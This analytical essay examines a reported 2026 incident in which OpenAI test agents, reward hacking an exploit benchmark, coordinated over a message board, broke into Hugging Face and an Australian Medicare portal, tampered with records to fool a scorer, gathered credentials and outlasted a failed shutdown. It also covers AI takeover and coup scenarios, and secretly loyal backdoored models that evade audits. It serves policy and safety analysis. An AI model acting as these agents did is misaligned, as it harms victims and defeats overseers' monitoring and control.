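The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). They also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into a user's account at another service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, which a great many organizations download.

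Between July 13 and 19, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator control of one of the company's own research clusters. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data.

The breach was serious but nowhere near a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face kept running. The case matters mainly because of how the agents behaved and how long it took anyone to notice.

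### Missed warnings

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. Sabin reports that the staff decided the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed an internal service. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. The people leading that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents had a new board by July 8.

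Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, with the help of AI, and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. OpenAI began to investigate only after an internal alert on July 19. It linked the attack to its agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

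Two of OpenAI's later findings are fairly encouraging. First, its current automated monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI already had such monitors at the time but had not applied them to these tests. Second, OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

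So OpenAI might have prevented the breach with precautions it already had. But it had tuned the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they will probably do worse on incidents that look different.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The trouble began with tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with a large reasoning budget rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

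Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. They then wrongly concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had got it, and they spent most of their later effort trying to fool that check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

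The agents also organized themselves to a surprising degree. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE[big], handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents persuaded others that had nearly used up their budgets to run experiments that might help the group but could ruin their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues doubt that a single agent of similar ability could have reached the milestones the group reached this way.

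More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. Many recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. One agent stopped because of this concern, then resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused outright, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

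Training probably made this behavior more likely. OpenAI found that during one training run, models sometimes earned rewards after probing or exploiting parts of their environment, and that they probed more often as the run went on. Agents also sent each other unauthorized messages more often as training progressed. OpenAI suspects they learned this from legitimate exercises in which they were supposed to cooperate.

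### The Medicare breach and other cases

A second case shows that an agent can start hacking outside a hacking test. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from government emails and text messages.

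| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Australian staff find the email almost 36 hours later |
| September 15 | They confirm that the flaw is real |

The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and described it in a speech at the United Nations. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

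By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. The cases vary a lot in seriousness. In one, a model trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task published a researcher's access token in a public code repository. In another, agents used developer keys they found online to get Census Bureau data.

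The total of 19 cases is hard to interpret. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching back through billions of runs, so such behavior may be very rare, searches may miss most of it, or both. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed, within weeks of the July attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI locked away the research model that carried out most of the July attack and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). In August it paused some other reinforcement learning for two weeks. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also began to reward models for stopping and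 saying so when a task is broken.

On September 20, after many of those changes, another research model got limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. An alert went off within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1.

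OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes a stricter approach in which training happens offline and the company's strongest models attack the barriers to find weaknesses. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is decent evidence that the company will shelve a product over misalignment, at least while the public is watching closely. It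 is also evidence that the problem persisted after the July model.

### Experiments on cheating that spreads

The July attack was a single event, so we can't tell from it whether the agents joined because of what they saw other agents do or because each was already inclined to. Sumer Vaid tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), with 17 experiments on six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the plan in advance to rule out choosing the analysis after seeing the results.

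Vaid first identified agents that rarely cheated alone, then let them see a teammate cheat and have the result accepted. After that, 94% of them cheated, and they kept cheating in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Seeing another agent cheat seems to make agents more likely to cheat, whether or not the cheat is accepted. Another possible explanation for the 94% is that agents saw a cheat accepted and reasonably concluded that the rules allowed it. But in that case rejecting the cheat should have deterred them, and Vaid found that rejection gave little protection.

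A developer that safety-tests agents one at a time could therefore find almost no cheating and then release a model that cheats readily in groups. The experiments support the idea that bad behavior spreads among agents, but cheating on a task is much less serious than attacking a company, let alone attacking people. They don't establish how bad the behavior can get before most agents refuse.

### Could many human-level AIs defeat humanity?

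Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could overpower humanity even if no single system were smarter than a very capable person. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system can immediately run a huge number of copies. If those copies shared an aim that conflicted with human interests, they could earn or steal money, find human allies, and build up hardware that people couldn't easily reach, becoming a threat similar to a hostile nation.

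The number of copies that could run for a year on the computing used in training is

copies = training compute ÷ (operations per second per copy × seconds in a year)

Suppose training takes 10^26 operations and each copy needs 10^13 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so running one copy for a year takes about 3.15 × 10^20 operations, and the computing used for training could run about 317,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky's figure was several hundred million because he used forecasts that human-level AI would take far more computing to train.

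The 10^13 figure is a guess, since developers rarely publish the size of their best models. It would fit a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, or piece of a word. Such a model needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so writing 50 tokens a second would take 10^13 operations per second. A model that needs ten times as many operations per token would allow about 32,000 copies, and one that needs a tenth as many would allow more than 3 million.

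The formula also assumes that the hardware runs models as efficiently as it trains them, which is often not true, and that the owner would use all of it to run copies. In other respects 317,000 is too low. Copies can run around the clock, so they would work as many hours as about 1.4 million full-time employees. And if training took 100 days, the same machines could run about 1.2 million copies at once.

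Two further assumptions matter more than the arithmetic. The first is that each copy can do what a capable person can, though all 317,000 copies would share any blind spot the model has. The second is that the copies all work toward one aim, against the wishes of the people running them. July's events are relevant to the second assumption but don't settle whether it is true.

### Agents that wanted to pass a test

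The agents in the Hugging Face breach were trying to get good scores, not to take over anything. Where they tampered with records of their actions, their stated reason was to fool an automated scorer, not people. Their activity fell off once many of their runs had ended and the break-in had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. A group like that has no reason to go on to try to take over the world.

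Karnofsky and others who worry about this would reply that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI doesn't have to want it for its own sake. The transcripts provide some support for this. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. The agents also targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure. An agent with a bigger goal and more time might find more power useful, and might see the people who could stop it as another obstacle.

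But this is an extrapolation. The agents gathered the access that seemed useful for a test over several days, and it doesn't follow that they would seek control of a country during longer projects. Developers will also try to train this behavior out, though the September incident and the shelved model suggest that progress is slow.

A disaster caused by an agent pursuing a minor goal seems more likely in the near term. An agent that breaks into a hospital network to find an answer could kill people without aiming to harm anyone. Forlini similarly names a bank or a hospital as a possible next target. One such accident probably wouldn't cause mass death, but several hundred agents sharing access to many essential systems could do much more damage, even if they were only trying to raise a test score.

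### The off switch

One objection to Karnofsky is that copies need hardware, which people can switch off. On the assumptions above, 317,000 copies would need at least about 3,200 H100 chips, which would have cost about $100 million in 2025. A data center of that size is hard to hide, and the July agents ran entirely on computers that OpenAI could shut down. To run copies elsewhere, the agents would also have needed the model's parameters, which are much harder to steal than a password.

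The off switch works only if somebody knows to use it. OpenAI didn't realize that its agents were attacking another company until a week after the breach. In September it knew within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Credentials for a security tool would also help an intruder avoid being noticed. If companies later depend on hundreds of thousands of agents for payroll, logistics and customer service, switching them all off on a suspicion would be very expensive, and managers would be tempted to wait for proof.

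A small group of copies is also easier to hide than a large one. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the 16 H100s that the draft international agreement would leave unmonitored could run about 1,600 copies, more than took part in the July message board. That is far too few to defeat humanity, but they might be able to carry out another breach like the one at Hugging Face.

On balance, the hardware objection is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover in the next few years, when most frontier models will run in a few companies' data centers. It will become less convincing if equally capable models spread to many operators, some of whom monitor their agents poorly or not at all.

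### Whether the copies would cooperate

Agents may also fail to coordinate, as they often did in July. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. One complained that another group's traffic was blocking its queue, and others refused to take part. A plot against humanity would have to be much better coordinated and stay secret for much longer.

Secrecy gets harder as more agents are involved. If each agent independently had one chance in a thousand of alerting a person, the chance that at least one of 700 would do so is about 50%. With 317,000 agents, it would be practically certain. People plotting a coup have the same problem, which is one reason large conspiracies tend to leak.

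However, copies of one model are not independent. If one copy reasons its way to staying quiet, most of the others probably will too, and Vaid's results suggest that copies also influence each other. Most of the agents that walked away in July seem to have refused to help but not warned anyone. Developers could train agents to report such things to people, which would take little effort and help a good deal even if only a small share of agents did it reliably.

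The July group's clumsiness is also only limited reassurance. The group still broke into dozens of servers, and an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the work. Later models will presumably coordinate better. Monitors will improve too, but the July agents would have been easy to monitor, because they wrote out their plans and made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Agents that did disguise it would be much harder to catch.

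The incident makes Karnofsky's argument somewhat more plausible but doesn't come close to proving it. It shows that hundreds of copies, none of them superintelligent, can adopt a shared aim that nobody gave them and cause harm pursuing it. It doesn't show that copies would hold such an aim for months, hide it from people, or keep going after someone shut them down.

A superintelligence-only ban would not have covered either model involved. The Sanders–Casar bill might have covered them through its list of forbidden traits, because the agents got around restrictions and hacked into computers. But developers mostly learn that a model has those traits by running tests like ExploitGym, so a flat ban on possessing such a system could discourage them from testing for the traits.

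### Would incident reporting help?

OpenAI published its cases under its own process. After the July attack, it also set up a new way for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). A legal duty to disclose such cases would matter most for companies less willing to publish embarrassing incidents.

Australia heard about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI had a record of it for at least the last 29 of those days, so if it had been required to notify victims within three days of discovery, Australia would have heard nearly four weeks sooner. Most of the delay came before discovery, and a notification deadline would not have shortened that. A reporting law therefore also needs to require monitoring, or companies could avoid having to report breaches by not looking for them. Governments would also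 have to set up a place to send reports, with staff who read them immediately.

Reports also help other developers. If OpenAI had published its May and June warnings promptly, Hugging Face might have been watching for such an attack, and other laboratories might have checked their own test environments. But a detailed report can teach people, and future models, how to get around controls. Sending the technical details to a regulator and publishing a summary would reduce that problem.

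### Containment standards

OpenAI itself now wants stricter rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use, though OpenAI admits that AI developers can't yet match that rigor. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, and others who host or use AI, to secure the systems they control. Such rules could be a good idea even though a large company can afford them more easily than its smaller rivals can.

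A standard that only required a secure test environment would not have prevented the July breach, because OpenAI had tested and validated its environment beforehand. Requirements that assume the barriers will fail are probably more useful. An inspector could check that monitors run on every test, that an alert reaches someone with the authority to stop the work, and that the shutdown works in a surprise drill, which would catch a failure like the one in September.

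Containment of this kind protects the public from models in training and testing, where the July and September incidents happened. It helps much less once a company sells agents meant to use the internet for customers. For those agents, limiting what each one may access and recording what it does would matter more than isolation.

The safeguards on public models also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Commercial models refused to help analyze the attack because the logs were full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. Victims of the next swarm will also need quick access to capable models, and a safety standard should include a way to provide it.

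### Liability

Making developers pay for the damage their agents do has a big advantage over a detailed standard because regulators don't have to know in advance which precautions work. A company that expects to pay has a reason to find out. Computer-crime laws usually require intent, and no person intended this attack, so a civil claim would more likely rest on negligence. A lawyer for Hugging Face could rely heavily on the June 27 alert to argue it. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has already sent OpenAI a subpoena.

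However, the payments might be too small to change much. Hugging Face's losses were probably trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and a developer would pay nothing for a near miss, even one that could easily have been a disaster. Strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careless, would at least spare victims having to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory.

Liability fails in the opposite way for a catastrophe. No company could pay for hundreds of thousands of deaths. The most it can lose is everything it owns, so damages above that amount give it no further reason to be careful. If AI had taken lasting control, there might be no court to sue in. Compulsory insurance would help with harms in the middle range, since an insurer would want to see the monitors and the shutdown drills before agreeing to cover a training run.

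None of these remedies works as well on small operators. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. A firm with 20 employees could then run a few hundred such agents with no monitoring, no safety case and very little money to pay damages. The company renting it the computers may be the only party able to both notice the problem and stop it.

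## The AI-enabled coup scenario and the concentration of power

AI agents that did only what their operators wanted would not have broken into Hugging Face, but they could be very useful to an operator who wanted to overthrow a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

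The argument that AI could enable a coup starts from the number of people a coup has always needed. Soldiers have to hold the capital, officials have to carry out the new leader's orders, and most of the rest of the state has to go along. Any of them can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back from using force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours.

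AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden inside AI systems, and exclusive access to powerful abilities. These require quite different levels of AI.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

A government could build most of a loyal AI workforce without anyone planning a coup. Agencies adopt AI because it is cheaper or better than staff, and each replacement removes a person who might have leaked a memo, resigned or called a lawyer. Eventually the head of government may need only a few people's agreement to act. If the AI systems follow the leader's personal instructions regardless of the law, they could carry out an illegal order the day it is given.

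The office work in this scenario would only need a system that could draft orders, run payrolls and keep lists of opponents as reliably as a competent civil servant, provided the government had many copies of it. The government probably would, because on the assumptions used above to test Karnofsky's argument, the hardware that trains one frontier model could run about 317,000 copies. That is about three and a half times the number of full-time staff in the East German secret police in 1989, which was about 91,000.

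Replacing soldiers and police is harder, because machines would have to search buildings, guard prisoners and hold streets. Drones can already kill people, but no robot force can yet occupy a city. But a leader wouldn't have to replace everyone. Someone who needs 5,000 willing supporters instead of 100,000 can choose them much more carefully and is more likely to keep the plan secret.

A ban on superintelligence alone would leave all of this lawful. According to its early summary, the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid AI that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. But a system that only processes a dictator's paperwork probably couldn't plan and carry out an overthrow itself, even if 100,000 copies of it made the coup possible.

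### Loyalties hidden inside a model

A plotter without authority over the government could try to tamper with the AI it buys. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI projects, who might build systems that are secretly loyal to them. In one of their examples, the armed forces deploy military robots that have passed every security test, and the robots then carry out a coup.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish crude loyalties in AI models from sophisticated ones. The crude version is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger, such as a phrase. Attackers can already implant backdoors. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to implant one in models of very different sizes. A model with a sophisticated loyalty would need no trigger and would work toward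 its master's goals in any situation. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their circumstances to do this, but may acquire them soon. Such a model would have to be very capable, but not superintelligent.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could find a narrow secret loyalty in a model. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to favor one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to commit acts such as sabotage or political violence. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

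The training worked well. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to set it off, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the right conditions, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting the model to reveal its loyalty, such as asking it directly or writing the start of its answer for it. Some of the auditors' questions drew on more inside knowledge than others.

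| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method, across the three model sizes |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus what sets this loyalty off | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, plus whom this one favors | 17% |

Each rate comes from only 30 answers, so 17% is five successes. An automated auditing program couldn't reliably tell the altered models from normal ones without being told whom they favored.

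Reading the training data worked much better. A second AI model, given random samples of the data, picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of it, though it also raised more false alarms at that level. At that rate, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 96% chance of containing at least one poisoned one. The same approach would do badly against the 250-document attack. If someone hid 250 documents among a billion, an auditor who read a million at random would have only about a 22% chance of seeing any of them.

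These models were small, and the auditors could only question them. Methods that examine a model's internal workings might do better. The bigger problem is that the head of an AI company is best placed to plant a loyalty in a model and also decides which data the auditors see.

### Exclusive access to powerful abilities

The remaining risk factor is that a few officials or executives could have sole use of AI that far surpasses human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They could use it to gain power until nobody could stop them. Of the three risk factors, this one requires the most capable AI, but it doesn't quite require superintelligence, because the AI would need to surpass experts in only those four fields.

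A mild form of exclusive access is already routine, because developers use their models before anyone else can. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, only the company and a few chosen testers could use a system that could take over a well-defended simulated network. That advantage lasted months at most, and governing a country takes far more than breaking into computers. Early access would matter much more if one group's AI began to automate AI research, because a lead of a few months might then grow until rivals could never catch up. A ban on superintelligence would help by limiting how far ahead anyone could get.

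Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy, thinks AI is unlikely to overthrow the government. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate on whether to ban the technology, he doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to do it, and said the company would probably call the government instead. This is some reassurance about a released model getting out of control, but much less about a coup, because plotters inside a company would have good reason not to release the model. Rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would also miss a model kept inside the company.

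### AI that obeys the wrong person

If the person giving the orders wants to seize power, success at alignment makes the problem worse. Dependable agents would be far more useful to a plotter than agents like the ones OpenAI lost control of in July.

A comment on the LessWrong page for *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that people who attempt an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power itself. They would have to trust the AI with the whole operation, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check.

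Davidson and colleagues propose that developers build AI systems that follow rules against helping anyone seize power, whoever gives the order. In effect, the AI would refuse orders as the Soviet troops did in 1991. But someone has to decide what the AI will refuse, and the US government and Anthropic clashed over this in early 2026.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic would not let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons that strike without human input. According to Bellan (2026), in *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that his department should be free to make any lawful use of the technology, regardless of a vendor's rules. He set a deadline in late February. TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request* reports that he threatened to label Anthropic a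 supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act if it didn't comply. The act lets the government direct private companies' output for national defense.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he wrote that fully autonomous weapons can't yet be relied on for the "critical judgment" that professional troops exercise every day. He had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. He also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's use of its models.

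The government then applied the label, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

The government's case was stronger than the threats made it look. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation already under way. Both points come from the appeals court's opinion, as reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). A commander can't base a plan on a tool that may stop halfway through a mission. Officials who answer to voters also have a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. Anthropic said in March that it agreed operational decisions belong to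 the military, and that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

The courts have split. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no real basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model. Her order allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but not to make its contractors drop unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

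On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, and found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

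The dispute bears on the coup scenario, although nobody in it was attempting a coup. A supplier that can refuse the state is a useful check if AI is replacing the people who might otherwise refuse orders. The check was weak in this case, since the Pentagon found another supplier almost immediately. It also gives a company that nobody elected considerable power over which operations the state can carry out with its product. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware. She wasn't persuaded that this justified punishing Anthropic, but the same difficulty is why hidden loyalties worry people.

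The surveillance exception may matter more than the weapons exception, because surveillance technology is further along. Ball told Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, that the government is not allowed to collect Americans' private data directly. But agencies can buy a lot of personal information from commercial brokers, so "any lawful use" could cover a great deal of surveillance.

Sorting through a whole population's communications used to take too many people. If each of 340 million Americans produces 5,000 tokens a day of messages, posts and transcribed calls, and a small model can read a million tokens for 10 cents, reading everything would cost about $170,000 a day, or $62 million a year. These are rough assumptions, but a large government could easily pay even ten times as much. The model wouldn't need to be anywhere near human level, so people's main protection is the law on who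 may obtain the data.

### How much resistance a coup would still meet

Even with AI, a would-be dictator in a rich democracy would still face courts, a legislature, regional governments and a press. These institutions defeat most attempts to seize power, and they deserve more weight than they usually get in scenarios about AI. But courts rely on officials and police to enforce their rulings. If AI systems that answer to the leader replace those people, a ruling may have no effect. The protection institutions provide therefore depends on how many people still work in them.

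Opposition parties, state governments and rival companies will have AI too, and could use it to detect a plot and organize against it. This is a good reply to the fear of exclusive access, at least while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. It is a weaker reply to the fear of a loyal workforce, because the leader's advantage then comes from controlling the state's own computers, which opponents wouldn't control even with an equally good model.

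The need for physical force remains the largest obstacle to an AI-enabled coup. For now, people have to detain the lawmakers and guard the television stations. But Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out. AI might help keep the rest out by spreading false orders or cutting communications, well before robots could replace soldiers.

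The most plausible danger over the next few years is probably an elected leader who already commands the army and uses AI so that fewer officials need to cooperate. A company's chief executive seizing power with a secret robot army seems much further off. Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone plotting it, and it requires different remedies.

### Whether a ban would itself concentrate power

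Ball's main objection to the *Statement on Superintelligence* is that enforcing it could produce the concentration of power that people fear. He says scientists can't reach the consensus needed to lift the ban without building at least large parts of a superintelligence, so an officially approved group would have to do it while everyone else was forbidden to. The result would be "a monopoly, perhaps a global governmental cartel". Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* reports that he considers this the worst possible way to build superintelligence, because governments already have armies, police and a monopoly on legitimate violence.

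In the debate he said this might lead to a society where a few people who control the technology rule, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and a large underclass has almost no say in anything. He thinks many kinds of regulation, including licensing, make that outcome more likely.

His opponent, Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark, didn't directly answer the point about a cartel. He argued that a law needn't mention superintelligence. Under his proposal, companies would have to convince independent experts that a system's harms were acceptably small, as drug makers do with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He would be happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the US government.

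The comparison with drugs suggests an answer to Ball. The FDA approves medicines but doesn't make them, and many companies compete to sell them. Under that model, the state would judge superintelligence without owning it. But a licensing agency can still favor obedient companies. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a president who wanted compliant suppliers could pressure companies through the charters they would need. The Pentagon dispute makes this concern plausible.

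Tegmark has also said that people were right to call for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that child labor is far easier to restrict. thezvi, who reports this exchange, also cites another critic's point that governments ban unsafe technologies without centralizing power.

Ball's argument is strongest against a temporary ban. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose, which is close to what Ball fears. His argument is much weaker against a permanent ban like the one Sanders proposed, since nobody would then need an approved place to build superintelligence. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had called for never building it.

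Leaving superintelligence legal could also concentrate power. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay that opposes developing superintelligence now, predicts that if the United States and China built it without major international reform, they would stop every other country from following, by force if necessary. Ball, too, worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. Ball's argument is a good reason to design a ban that involves more than one government and more than one branch of each, but not a good reason to think that power would stay dispersed without a ban.

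### Limits on military and police use

Contract terms are a weak safeguard because the buyer can go elsewhere. Congress could write limits like Anthropic's two exceptions into law, so that they applied to every supplier and administration. A president planning a coup would presumably be willing to break that law, but it would give officers and engineers a clear legal reason to refuse to help. Developers could train models to refuse on the same grounds without setting military policy themselves.

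The rules for autonomous weapons should probably be stricter at home than abroad. An air defense system that fires automatically at missiles poses little danger to democracy, while armed machines that patrol a capital pose a great deal. A legislature could require every such unit to include a human officer with the power to stop the machines, and cap how many machines one person may command. These rules would make the units somewhat less efficient, but anyone attempting a coup would still need some cooperation from others.

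The United States already has some protection against a coup because it has about 18,000 separate law enforcement agencies, and no president can simply replace all their chiefs. It would lose much of that protection if most agencies came to rely on one company's AI, with one set of instructions that someone could change centrally.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

The results from Lamerton and Roger suggest that a government shouldn't accept an interview that turns up nothing suspicious as proof that a model is loyal to nobody. Auditors need the training data and records of who changed it, and the company must not be able to edit those records undetected. Banerjee and Aarne recommend both, as well as examining the model's internals and monitoring it in use, on the assumption that some tampering will get through. They consider all of these defenses badly underdeveloped and doubt that market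 incentives will fix that. They propose that the government organize exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models, which would show how much the existing checks miss.

Their proposals rely heavily on the executive branch, including the intelligence agencies. That makes sense against foreign spies, but less so if the hidden loyalty is to the president, or to a company chief whom the president likes. At least some auditors should answer to the legislature or the courts.

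### Shared access

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their strongest systems with several institutions, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. If a legislature's investigators and a country's courts had models as good as the president's, they would be more likely to detect a plot. With several suppliers, one company's secretly loyal model wouldn't control every critical system. The Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic weakens this protection, whatever its legal merits, because it leaves the military with one fewer supplier.

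Wider access to the models would make a coup harder, but it would also make biological and cyber misuse easier. Giving the models to a few dozen vetted public bodies instead of everyone would get most of the protection against coups with much less risk of misuse. A leader who could choose those bodies would be tempted to leave out hostile ones, so the list should be set in law.

### Constitutional checks

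The Anthropic case shows that independent courts can check the government, but slowly. A judge ruled against the government six months after the dispute began, whereas a coup can be over in a day.

Automatic checks would suit the problem better. The AI systems that run an army or a ministry could, for example, send a copy of every unusual order to the legislature, or block the use of force inside the country until officials from two branches of government had approved it. A plotter would need technicians to disable these checks, and some of them might refuse or report the plot. Engineers would have to build the checks in while AI is still only assisting officials, because a leader with an obedient AI workforce would have little reason to agree to them.

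## Gradual disempowerment and the loss of human influence

People could also lose control of their institutions without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. For example, a government that ruins its taxpayers runs out of money, and a newspaper without readers closes.

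Institutions' dependence on human work is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI took over most of the work, institutions could keep running, perhaps better than before, with less and less reason to give people what they want. People would also have less deliberate control over institutions, since they need an income to influence companies through what they buy, and governments listen to voters partly because they need voters' cooperation. In the mildest version, people live comfortably but have little say. In the worst, they can't secure even food and shelter, and can't reverse what has happened.

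### How the loss spreads

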